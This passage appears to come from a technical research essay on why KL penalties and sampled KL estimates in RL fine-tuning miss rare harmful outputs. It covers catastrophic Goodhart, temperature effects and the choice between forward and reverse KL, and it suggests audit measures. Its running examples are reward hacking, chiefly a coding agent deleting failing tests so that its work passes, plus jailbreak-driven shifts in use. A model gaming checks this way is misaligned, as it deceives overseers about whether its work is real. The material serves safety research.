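The bounds are also too optimistic for the released model, because they treat the policy as fixed during training. A run that never samples a harmful output bounds only the average probability over the whole run, and a policy that became likely to produce one only late in training would have generated most of its completions before then. R1-Zero's last 400 steps produced 204,800 completions. If only those resemble the final model's outputs, the bound rises to 1 in 68,000, or about 59,000 outputs a day. Sampling the finished model separately avoids this problem, because every completion then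 comes from the model being released.

Completions of the same prompt aren't independent evidence either. If certain prompts always trigger a harmful answer and all others never do, eight clean completions of one prompt provide no more evidence than one. InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 distinct prompts, so if every completion were clean, the upper bound on the share of harmful prompts would be roughly 1 in 10,000. That is about eight times weaker than the bound in the table.

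R1-Zero's training sampled 16 completions per prompt, which gives very little evidence about any single prompt. If an answer appears in none of the 16, the 95% upper confidence bound on how often the policy gives that answer to that prompt is still 17%.

### Prompts that training leaves out

These calculations apply only to the kinds of prompt in the run. The GSM8K run generated about 538,000 completions, all to school arithmetic problems. For questions about cleaning products, N is zero, so the upper bound on p is 1. The update can still change how the model answers those questions, but the logged KL includes no term for them.

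A prompt that is rare in training can also become common in use. Suppose one training prompt in a million has a certain odd wording, and the policy gives a harmful answer to it 10% of the time. The harmful answer then has a probability of 1 in 10 million per training completion. R1-Zero's run was long enough for about 333,000 groups of 16 completions, so a run of that size would have a 72% chance of never including the wording. If users later discover that the wording produces harmful answers and use it in one prompt in 10,000, those answers become a hundred times as frequent. At 4 billion messages a day, that is 40,000 harmful answers a day.

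Wu and Hilton give this kind of shift as a main reason for caring about very small probabilities. They cite jailbreaks, prompts people design to get around a model's safeguards, as the adversarial case. In their experiments, only the input is random. The model always picks its top-scoring token, so an output is rare only because few inputs lead to it.

This gap in a run's coverage is the easiest for an auditor to narrow. The auditor can run both models on prompts that resemble real use, and computing the log-ratios takes no more work than during training, but it is hard to know which prompts to include.

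### Temperature and truncated sampling

Trainers don't always sample from the policy's own distribution. Many sampling programs divide the model's raw scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities, and a temperature below 1 makes unlikely tokens even less likely. If there are only two tokens to choose from and one has probability p, its odds change from p/(1 − p) to (p/(1 − p))^(1/T).

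For a harmful token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the effect is large:

| Temperature | Probability of the token | Completions needed for a 95% chance of sampling it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 520,000 | 1.6 million |
| 0.6 | 1 in 4.6 million | 14 million |

If training samples at a temperature of 0.6, even a run the size of R1-Zero's would have about a 32% chance of never sampling the token. If the assistant later runs at a temperature of 1, users will get it once in 10,000 answers. The difference helps developers if the assistant runs at a lower temperature than training did. An auditor should therefore compare the sampling settings used in training and deployment.

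Top-p sampling can remove such a token, as in the "Sorry" example, and increasing N then can't bring it back. But truncation doesn't remove every rare completion. Suppose a harmful answer requires ten tokens in a row, each with probability 0.3, where the only alternative at each step has probability 0.7. The answer's probability is about 1 in 170,000, yet top-p sampling at 0.99 keeps all ten tokens. A temperature of 0.6 would make the answer about 70 times rarer, because it lowers the probability of each of the ten tokens.

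Training also never samples what the policy would write past the limit on completion length, so the sampled KL penalty doesn't measure changes there. This matters most for agents trained on short tasks and deployed on long ones.

### No reward signal for unsampled outputs

An output that the trainer never samples has no term in the reward part of the update either. To a first approximation, one training step changes the log-probability of an unsampled completion z by

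Δ ln π(z) ≈ η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ⟨∇ln π(yᵢ), ∇ln π(z)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product of two gradients. It is positive when a change that makes the sampled completion yᵢ more likely also makes z more likely. If the model stored a separate score for every completion, the inner products would be almost zero and the probability of z would barely change. In a neural network, all completions share weights, so rewarding one completion can raise the probability of others that resemble it. This generalisation is the only way a run can create an acquired output that it never samples.

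In the coding example, the trainer may often sample a program that skips a slow test but never sample one that deletes tests. If skipping earns a reward and the gradients of the two programs' log-probabilities point in similar directions, deletion becomes more likely too. The KL penalty on skipping affects deletion through the same inner product of gradients. Suppose skipping has a GRPO advantage of 1.73 and has become 20 times as likely as under the reference. With β at 0.04 and k2 in the loss, the penalty subtracts 0.04 · ln 20, or 0.12, and the remaining 1.61 still makes both behaviours more likely. The calculation doesn't include deletion's own log-ratio, which may be 9.2 by then.

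The lack of a reward signal for unsampled outputs can occasionally help. If deleting the tests would count as passing them, the reward can't directly reinforce deletion until the policy samples a program that does it. If one program in a group of 16 deletes the tests and the other 15 fail, that program gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87.

### McAllester and Stratos's limit on KL lower bounds

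A theorem in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) seems to settle whether a sample can reveal a large divergence. It concerns methods that calculate a number B as a lower bound on KL(P‖Q), using a full description of the distribution P and N samples from the distribution Q. Such a method is distribution-free and high-confidence if, for every P and Q, B is no higher than the true KL with probability at least 1 − δ. McAllester and Stratos prove that for N ≥ 2 and any Q, a method that meets this condition gives a B of at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

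The proof replaces Q with a mixture that is very hard to tell apart from it:

Q̃ = (1 − 1/N) · Q + (1/N) · P

Since Q̃ gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under P, KL(P‖Q̃) can't exceed ln N. Each draw from Q̃ comes from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The chance that N draws all come from Q is (1 − 1/N)^N, the detection formula again, and it is at least 1/4. In that case the samples look exactly like samples from Q. A method that often gave a value above ln N on samples from Q would therefore also do so on samples from Q̃, where it would be wrong too often to keep its guarantee.

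If the limit applied to training logs, a batch of 1,024 samples could certify at most 6.9 nats, and all of R1-Zero's completions together could certify only 15.5. The 4,000-token completions from the last section had an average log-ratio of about 20 nats, which would take 485 million samples to certify.

In practice, 100 completions would be enough to estimate that average to within about 0.6 nats, because a trainer can look up the probability that each model gave to every sampled completion. The theorem assumes this information is unavailable. Its proof requires samples from Q and Q̃ to look identical, and the probabilities distinguish them. Even in the test-deletion example, the −0.0001 on ordinary completions is slight evidence of an output that the batch doesn't contain, though in a real run the ordinary differences between the models would hide it.

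The theorem also assumes that the samples come from the second distribution in KL(P‖Q), but trainers sample from the policy, which is the first distribution in the reverse KL. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) gives a version with n samples from each distribution, and the limit is again the logarithm of n. That version covers both directions of the KL, but it still assumes that the probabilities are unknown.

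If the outputs' probabilities are known, a sample can give a large lower bound on the reverse KL. Suppose the outputs missing from the sample have total probability p under the policy and q under the reference. They contribute at least p · ln(p/q) to the KL, which is never less than −q/e. Since q is at most 1, the missing outputs can reduce the KL by at most 1/e, or about 0.37 nats, however many there are.

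Outputs that were never sampled can increase the KL divergence without limit, because p · ln(p/q) goes to infinity as q approaches zero, where p is the policy's probability of an output and q is the reference's. An auditor who wants to show that the policy has stayed close to the reference needs an upper bound on the divergence, and no finite sample of completions can provide one without further assumptions.

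A sampled KL estimate can completely miss a change in how often a model produces a rare output. Suppose the reference model writes a harmless but odd output once in 10,000 completions and deletes tests once in 100 million. Training swaps the two probabilities and changes nothing else. The true KL is 0.00092 nats, but every other completion has a log-ratio of exactly zero. In 90% of batches of 1,024 completions, neither rare output appears, so k1 and k3 would both be zero even with exact log-probabilities.

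### What the exact next-token KL adds

The exact next-token KL covers the whole vocabulary at each position, so it can reflect the policy's probability of a harmful token that was never sampled there, but only at positions that some sampled completion reached.

Suppose a coding agent has to open the test file before it can delete the tests, and each action takes a single token. The policy and the reference model open the file equally often. In all three rows below, the policy deletes the tests once in 10,000 completions and the reference does so once in 100 million. The last column gives the share of batches of 1,024 completions in which the exact sum is above zero.

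| Both models open the test file | Policy then deletes | Reference then deletes | Batches that register the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 100% |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 99.997% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | always | 1 in 10,000 | 9.7% |

In the first row, every completion reaches the decisive position, and the exact sum gives the correct 0.00082 nats each time. In the second row, about ten completions per batch open the test file. At that position the next-token KL is 0.082 nats, whether or not the agent goes on to delete anything. In the third row, nine batches out of ten contain no completion that opens the file, so the exact sum for those batches is zero, as it would be if the models were identical.

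The exact sum therefore helps when the steps leading up to the harm are common and one unlikely token would lead to it. For example, an assistant might almost always refuse a dangerous request but give "Sure" a small and growing probability as its first token. The sum doesn't help when the agent misbehaves only in a situation it rarely gets into. Covering that situation requires deliberately putting the agent there or using methods built to find rare events.

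Even at visited positions, the change can be hard to see in the total KL. If ordinary token log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1, each position has a next-token KL of about 0.005 nats. That is six times the 0.00082 in the first row, and a 4,000-token completion adds up thousands of these terms. While the software has the full next-token distributions in memory, it can also check tokens individually and list those with a log-ratio above a threshold such as 5 and a probability under the policy above one in a million. In the first two rows, this would flag the deletion token, which has a log-ratio of 9.2, even if no deletion was sampled. The probability threshold excludes tokens that are nearly impossible under both models, whose log-ratios are probably too erratic to be useful.

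### Logging the largest log-ratio

Most training code stores only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, so the list above isn't available during the run. The best substitute is the largest token log-ratio in each batch, which jumps to 9.2 when one of the 1,024 completions contains the deletion. If the log-ratios of the other 4 million tokens were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest would be about 0.5. Real log-ratios have longer tails, so an auditor would have to base the alarm threshold on the run's history.

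Computing the maximum log-ratio takes almost no extra compute, because the trainer has already computed every log-ratio. The maximum is most useful if the code also saves the text of the completion that produced it. A value of 9.2 could come from an unusual variable name or a deleted test, and only a person or a classifier reading the completion can tell which. Saving the hundred completions with the highest log-ratios from the whole run would protect against a threshold that is set too high.

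If the run replaces its reference model, the code should also compute the maximum against the original model. Neither maximum will flag an inherited output such as the toxic cleaning advice, even when the run samples it, because the output's log-ratio is zero.

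## What an exact KL penalty would allow

An exact reverse KL penalty over whole completions, with the correct gradient, would account for outputs that a sample misses, but it would still allow many rare harmful outputs. The penalty depends on how much probabilities change, and raising an output's probability from almost zero to very low is a small change.

### The price of one output

Let an output have probability q under the reference and ε under the policy, and let all other completions keep their relative proportions. The reverse KL is then

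ε · ln(ε/q) + (1 − ε) · ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − q)] ≈ ε · [ln(ε/q) − 1]

The approximation holds when ε is small and q is much smaller than ε. In the coding example from the first section, training raises the chance of deleting the failing tests from one in a billion to one in 100,000. This adds 0.00001 · (9.2 − 1), or about 0.00008 nats, to the KL divergence.

The formula depends only on the two probabilities, not on what the output does. Deleting a test therefore incurs the same KL penalty as adding a pointless comment if both started equally rare and became equally common. The formula also applies to a class of completions, such as all programs that delete a test, with q and ε as the total probabilities of the class.

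The final probability ε multiplies the whole expression, while the starting probability q only appears inside a logarithm. An output that stays rare is therefore cheap even if the reference almost never produced it:

| Final probability | Cost in nats, starting from 1 in 10⁹ | Cost in nats, starting from 1 in 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.000006 | 0.00003 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00008 | 0.0003 |
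| 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

Making the starting point a billion times rarer raises the cost by a factor of between two and five.

### What a cap on the KL guarantees

Some trainers adjust β during the run to hold the KL near a target. An auditor might then ask how common a harmful output could become without breaking the cap. The data-processing inequality answers this. It states that merging outcomes into groups never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. If we merge all completions into two groups, harmful and harmless, with a harmful share of p under the policy and q under the reference, we get

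KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The largest p that a cap allows is the value at which the right-hand side equals the cap. A policy can reach this value by changing only the total probability of each group, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

| Cap on the KL per completion, in nats | Event with q = 1 in 10⁹ can reach | Event with q = 1 in 10¹⁸ can reach |
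|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
| 6.76 | 36% | 17% |
| 10 | 52% | 25% |

The 6.76 nats is the divergence Amini and colleagues measured between their film-review model and its reference after mild fine-tuning. Few useful training runs could stay within the cap of 0.01 nats, and even that cap lets a one-in-a-billion event become about 800,000 times as common. At the earlier figure of 4 billion messages a day, four harmful outputs a day could become about three million if every message gave the model an opportunity to produce one. Guaranteeing that the event's probability stays below one in a million would require a cap of 0.000006 nats.

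These are worst cases. If a policy has a KL of 6.76 nats, the divergence will normally come from changes that the reward favours, but a low KL can't rule out the worst case.

Averaging the KL over prompts can also hide a large change on a few of them. If the reference gives an answer a one-in-a-billion probability and the policy makes it certain, the KL on that prompt is ln(10⁹), or 20.7 nats. If this happens on only one prompt in 1,000 and the policy matches the reference on all the others, the average KL is about 0.02 nats.

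### The best policy under a KL penalty

How much of this room a policy uses depends on the reward. With an exact penalty, the objective is the average reward R minus β times the reverse KL, and it has a known best policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*), which is largest when π equals π*. (GRPO's usual penalty leads to a different best policy.)

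If one output earns a reward A higher than every other output, its odds under π* are its odds under the reference multiplied by exp(A/β). The table uses A = 1 and a reference probability of one in a billion.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability at the optimum | Reverse KL of the optimum, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 in a billion | 0.000000001 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 0.0002 |
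| 0.05 | 485 million | 33% | 6.1 |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | 99% | 20.4 |

The output goes from very rare to almost certain over a narrow range of β. The midpoint is β = A/ln(1/q), here 0.048, where the reward advantage equals the KL penalty for making the output certain. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they tuned a fixed β. Once their agent had found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When they raised β enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything.

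The advantage of 1 is correct only if every other completion earns less, which is often false. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 and the reference writes an honest solution half the time. Deleting the tests also earns 1, so the optimum multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and deletion stays 500 million times less likely than an honest solution. Its probability can't exceed two in a billion at any β. If the reference has no realistic chance of solving the problem, this limit disappears and the 99% in the table applies. A pass-or-fail reward is therefore most dangerous on problems that the model can't solve.

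The formula describes the policy a perfect optimiser would reach. A real run that never samples a deletion will often stop far short of that policy, but this is luck rather than an effect of the penalty, since the objective itself favours the deletion.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the reward π* gains over the reference equals β times the sum of the reverse and forward KL. For the row with β = 0.1, the gain is 0.00002, which matches an extra reward of 1 earned twice in 100,000 completions. The paper also considers a proxy reward, which only approximates what the developer wants. The loss from optimising the proxy instead of the true reward scales with the proxy's error and with 1/β, so halving β roughly doubles the loss from a given error.

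### Inherited outputs

An output inherited from the reference model, such as the toxic cleaning advice from the first section, incurs no KL penalty. If the reward doesn't distinguish that advice from other answers, π* keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model.

A reward that does penalise the advice will make it rarer. If its reward is 1 below that of other answers and β is 0.1, its odds fall by a factor of 22,000. They can't reach zero, because exp(R/β) is positive for any finite reward. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the policy with the highest return, counting the penalty, therefore still has some probability of bad outputs, so a developer who wants a lower probability has to give up some return.

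Removing a rare output that has probability p under π* lowers the objective by only −β · ln(1 − p), or about β · p. With p at one in ten million and β at 0.1, the decrease is a hundred-millionth of a unit of reward. The exact penalty therefore does little to hinder or help the removal of a rare inherited output, and the difficulty is finding the output and knowing how to remove it.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

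Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail to prevent this even when the policy incurs almost no penalty. They split the proxy reward U into the true quality V of a completion and an error X, so U = V + X. The effect of optimisation depends on how often X is extremely large.

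A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax). Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite average. For any target M and any KL budget, however small, another distribution has an average above M and a KL from Q within the budget.

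The proof is an application of the cost formula. Pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, leaving the proportions on either side alone. Values above t now contribute at least c to the average, and the KL is at most about

(c/t) · ln[1/P(X > t)]

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL penalty goes to zero as t rises, while the gain stays at c or more.

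The next table applies this with c = 10 to a power law, P(X > t) = 1/t³, and an exponential distribution, P(X > t) = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | Cost with the power law | Cost with the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the exponential distribution, moving probability to rarer and more extreme values does not reduce the KL needed to raise the average by 10. Another way to raise it by 10 needs somewhat less KL, but still 7.6 nats. Theorem 2 shows that for light-tailed distributions in general, limiting the KL limits the average, and the change in the average goes to zero as the KL does.

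Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, and any reweighting of completions corresponds to some policy. Kwa and colleagues reweight completions by reward alone, so completions with equal rewards keep their relative proportions. The KL between the reweighted and original models is therefore no larger than the KL between their reward distributions.

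Together, the theorems describe a policy with an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL from the reference, and, if true quality is light-tailed, a true quality no better than the reference's. Nearly all of its completions look like the reference's, but very occasionally it writes something that the reward function scores extremely high. These completions are acquired rare outputs, and an exact KL penalty doesn't prevent them.

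A reader of the forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that a model could only learn to write the extreme completions if they appeared during training, and that their large rewards would make them easy to spot as outliers. The reply called this a fair criticism, and the post now describes such a policy as "difficult" to tell from the base model instead of "impossible". The reply still raised a concern about future training methods that generalise well to situations they never sampled, or that people can't inspect.

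The objection seems right for current methods, as long as somebody checks the rewards. In the last row of the table, the reference exceeds the threshold once in 10¹⁸ completions, so no run would find those completions by chance. If the policy started writing them once in 100,000 completions, a run the size of R1-Zero's could sample dozens, each with a reward above a million. A log of the largest reward in each batch would show these rewards, but it wouldn't reveal a test deletion that earns the same reward of 1 as an honest solution.

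Kwa and colleagues also trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true quality and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted β to aim for a KL of 0.5. Partway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" somewhat too often. Later, the proxy reward passed one billion and the completions consisted largely of "the". This shows that an extreme reward can overwhelm an adaptive penalty. It is weaker evidence for the low-KL policy in the theorem, because a model that often writes such text has probably gone well past a KL of 0.5.

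### When the error is light-tailed

Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, where the error and the true quality are independent and light-tailed, and the quality has no upper limit. The true quality of the best policy then grows without bound as β goes to zero. The printed proof appears to assume part of its conclusion, but the result is easy to check for normal distributions. In that case, multiplying by exp(U/β) raises the average quality by its variance divided by β, and the average error by its variance divided by β. With standard deviations of 2 for the quality and 1 for the error, a β of 0.5 raises the average proxy by 10, with 8 from quality and 2 from error.

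Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. A footnote in their paper describes an error that has a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary completions, those whose quality is within one standard deviation of the average, and is zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary completions with large errors. The footnote gives the limit of the true quality under strong optimisation as 0. It should be 1, the top of the ordinary range, because a better completion needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. With either limit, the true quality stops improving while the proxy keeps rising.

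El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same question without a KL penalty. They consider only outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and examine what happens to the true goal as that threshold rises. They also find that the result depends on the tail of the error, and that with long tails, optimising the proxy can harm the goal.

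*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption in two examples. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more. Raising the proxy still improves the goal, but dependence changes how fast. With standard deviations of 2 for the goal and 1 for the error, about 80% of a high proxy score comes from the goal if the two are independent, and about 71% if their covariance is 1. In the second, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, so pushing the proxy up drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter tail makes this happen faster in this model, because each large error then goes with an even lower value of the goal. The weight of the tail alone therefore isn't enough to predict the damage.

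### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward models produce heavy-tailed rewards in practice. They used a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and 16,000 short completions from Llama 2 7B-chat with Starling. The small model's rewards were roughly normal, as were Starling's rewards for the Llama completions, but Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous. Overall, the results suggest light tails, at least as far as 16,000 or 30,000 samples can show.

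Random sampling reaches the extreme tail slowly, so they also searched for high-reward strings directly, using a technique developed for finding adversarial prompts. The result is the paper's best evidence that a KL penalty can offer some protection. The highest-reward string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average reward.

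The signs in the printed calculation are inconsistent. The cost appears as α(log α − 1339.70) with α = 0.01, which is −13.44. The log-probability is negative and the formula subtracts it, so the second sign should be a plus:

0.01 · (ln 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats

The printed expression for the gain, 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.0190, not the stated 0.02571. Getting 0.02571 requires adding 0.3329 instead of subtracting it, so Llama's average reward was presumably −0.3329. The conclusion holds with either number. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could sample only from the best one in 630,000 of Llama's own completions and gain far more.

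The penalty works here because the string is gibberish, and the reference model assigns it about as little probability as it assigns to noise. Kwa and colleagues limited the search to 133 tokens, so the string's log-probability is about −10 per token. Picking each token at random from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 would give −10.4.

Even this protection depends on β. Writing the string every time would add 1,340 nats of KL and raise the reward by 2.57 over an average completion, so the string would score higher than an average completion after the penalty if β were below 0.0019. Several of the runs in the first section used smaller values, though their reward scales differ. Fluent completions with somewhat lower rewards than the string would probably still score higher than it after the penalty.

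Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed true quality falling as a policy optimised a small reward model too far, which shouldn't happen if the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the two aren't independent, and that whatever triggers a large error also tends to make the completion worse. They conclude that the KL term alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

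### Bounded rewards

Bounding the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average reward can rise above the reference policy's by at most √(KL/2), which is about 0.07 at a KL of 0.01 nats. Rewards that only check a final answer are already bounded.

There is some evidence that limits help with reward models too. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the KL coefficient in PPO from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but increased the model's win rate. A lower ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. The KL result is also decent evidence that the penalty itself guards against ordinary over-optimisation.

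The limit has to apply to each completion's reward. Kwa and colleagues show that limiting the average reward instead makes matters worse. Once the average is near its ceiling, the policy can gain almost nothing except by reducing the KL. With heavy-tailed errors, it can do that by keeping a few extreme completions and letting the quality of the rest fall back to the reference's level. They also note that clipping can distort a reward. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped profits would get the same reward for every loss beyond the clipping limit, however large.

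Another remedy is to replace the KL with a divergence that reacts more strongly to large ratios. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a Rényi divergence limits how far the reward can inflate.

Bounded rewards do little about the problem at the start of this section. The optimal policy there deletes tests 99% of the time with a reward advantage of 1, which any pass-or-fail reward can produce. A bound keeps one extreme score from dominating training, but training can still favor a harmful shortcut that scores as well as real success.

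### Expensive and cheap outputs

The next table shows the KL penalty for four outputs, calculated with the penalty formula. The policy learns to produce the first three. The answer that begins with "Sure" represents compliance with a dangerous request that the reference model accepts once in 10,000 attempts.

| Output | Probability under the reference | Cost of 1 in 100,000 | Cost of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
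| Adversarial string | e^(−1,340) | 0.013 nats | 13.3 nats |
| Deleting the failing tests | 1 in 10⁹ | 0.00008 nats | 0.15 nats |
| "Sure" to a dangerous request | 1 in 10,000 | already above this | 0.036 nats |
| Toxic cleaning advice, inherited | 1 in 10⁷ | 0 if left at 1 in 10⁷ | 0 if left at 1 in 10⁷ |

An exact KL penalty is large when the policy often writes strings to which the reference model assigns almost no probability. It is small for harmful text that resembles ordinary text. Most of the harms that worry developers are of this second kind, because dangerous instructions, bad medical advice and programs that cheat are all fluent, and a model's web training data contains similar text.

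The relevant q is the total probability of all the phrasings that do the same harm. A single 200-token answer might have a probability of e^(−100) simply because there are so many ways to phrase it, so using that probability as q would overestimate the penalty. If a policy raises the probability of all these phrasings by the same factor, the penalty for doing so depends only on their total probability before and after.

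The experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows how little an odd but simple behaviour can add to the KL. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by Mixtral, an open language model. The agent's reward was the sentiment of the student's replies, and Mixtral was also the reference policy. Instead of using a penalty, they built the agent's policy so that its KL over a whole 256-token episode couldn't exceed a set limit of 10 or 20 nats.

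With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, Mixtral also assigned a high probability to silence, so each further empty line added very little. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model's teacher above the 20-nat one in 88.7% of cases and above the 10-nat one in 84.7%.

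Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though their KL per token was lower. Over a 256-token transcript, 20 nats averages only 0.08 nats per token. An auditor tracking that average would see a small number even though the policy had abandoned its task, so Cohen and colleagues advise considering the total KL.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the small KL penalty to the reference being an imitator. A model trained to predict people has to leave some probability for things that people would never do, because its data can't rule them out. They doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations, the frequency that corresponds to 10 nats. A policy can therefore be close to the reference in KL but very far from the people the reference imitates. Their main theorem is about an idealised Bayesian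 imitator. It shows that after any simple event that has never happened before, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward with a KL divergence from the imitator that doesn't grow with the length of the episode. No real model is such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say their experiment supports only parts of the argument.

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but changing the reference, though they don't yet have a practical way to build one. The new reference would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an action those people would never take gets a probability of zero, and no policy with a finite KL to the reference could take it. Where the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system would have to use the remaining probability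 to ask a person for help.

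## What the penalty used in GRPO allows

GRPO usually puts the k3 penalty in the loss, where it follows the forward KL, so the limits in the last section don't apply to it. Its limits are looser for outputs that training has made more likely, because its push against further increases stops growing once an output is a few times as likely as it was under the reference model.

### A coefficient that stays below 1

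When the trainer samples an output, k3 in the loss multiplies the gradient of that output's log-probability by 1 − r, whereas a penalty that follows the gradient of the reverse KL multiplies it by the log-ratio.

| Log-ratio | Times as likely as under the reference | Reverse-KL coefficient | k3 coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 15 | 0.9999997 |

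To see what this does on average, take a softmax over outputs, in which each output has its own raw score. Raising the score of output z raises ln π(z) by 1 − π(z) per unit and lowers every other log-probability by π(z). A penalty with coefficient c(y) therefore pushes the score of z down, on average, by

π(z) · [c(z) − mean of c]

If z has probability q under the reference and ε under the policy, the push from k3 is ε · (1 − q/ε) = ε − q, because the mean of c is zero. For the reverse KL, the mean of c is the KL itself. This is tiny if z is still rare and nothing else has changed, so the push is about ε · ln(ε/q). If training has raised the probability of test deletion from one in a billion to one in 100,000, the reverse KL pushes about nine times as hard as k3.

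The reward pushes the other way. If z earns A more than every other output, the same formula gives an upward push of ε · (1 − ε) · A. Subtracting β times the k3 push leaves

ε · (1 − ε) · A − β · (ε − q)

When z is still rare but its probability ε is already far above q, this is about ε · (A − β). If A is larger than β, the score rises until ε reaches about 1 − β/A. If A is smaller than β, ε stops growing at about q · β/(β − A). For example, if A is half of β, z ends up twice as likely as under the reference.

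So k3 in the loss holds a rare output down well when A is below β, but can't hold it back at all when A is above β. This derivation is for a single choice with an exact average gradient.

### The best policy under a forward-KL penalty

The closed form that Tang and Munos give for the best policy under a forward-KL penalty confirms the threshold:

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − R(y))

λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it has to be larger than the highest reward. Suppose β is 0.1, deleting the tests earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the reference deletes tests once in a billion completions. λ is then barely above 1. All the other outputs together get 0.1/1, or 10% of the probability, and deletion gets the remaining 90%. Under the reverse KL with the same settings, deletion would reach only 2 in 100,000.

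The forward KL averages over the reference's outputs, which almost never include the deletion, so it penalizes making the deletion common only because that takes probability away from everything else. If the policy writes the deletion 90% of the time, the forward KL is −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.23, well below the 0.9 of reward the deletion earns. The reverse KL of the same policy is 18.3 nats, a penalty of 1.83, which is more than the reward.

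The next table keeps the reward advantage at 1 and the reference probability at one in a billion.

| β | Optimum under the forward KL | Optimum under the reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 in a billion | 1.6 in a billion |
| 1 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in a billion |
| 0.5 | 50% | 7 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2 in 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 33% |
| 0.04 | 96% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | practically 100% |

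The choice of divergence makes a large difference for β between roughly 0.05 and 1. Below that range, almost all of the optimal policy's outputs are deletions under either divergence. Most of the published runs in the first section used a β of 0.04 or less, so replacing k3 with a correct gradient without also raising β would not protect them against an output like this.

The β that a forward-KL penalty needs also hardly depends on how rare the output is under the reference. To keep test deletion below one in a million, a forward-KL penalty needs a β of about 1, whether the reference deletes tests once in 10⁹ or once in 10¹⁸ completions. A reverse-KL penalty needs 0.145 in the first case and 0.036 in the second. A reverse-KL penalty is therefore somewhat more effective when the reference makes an output extremely unlikely, but k3 in the loss gains almost nothing from this.

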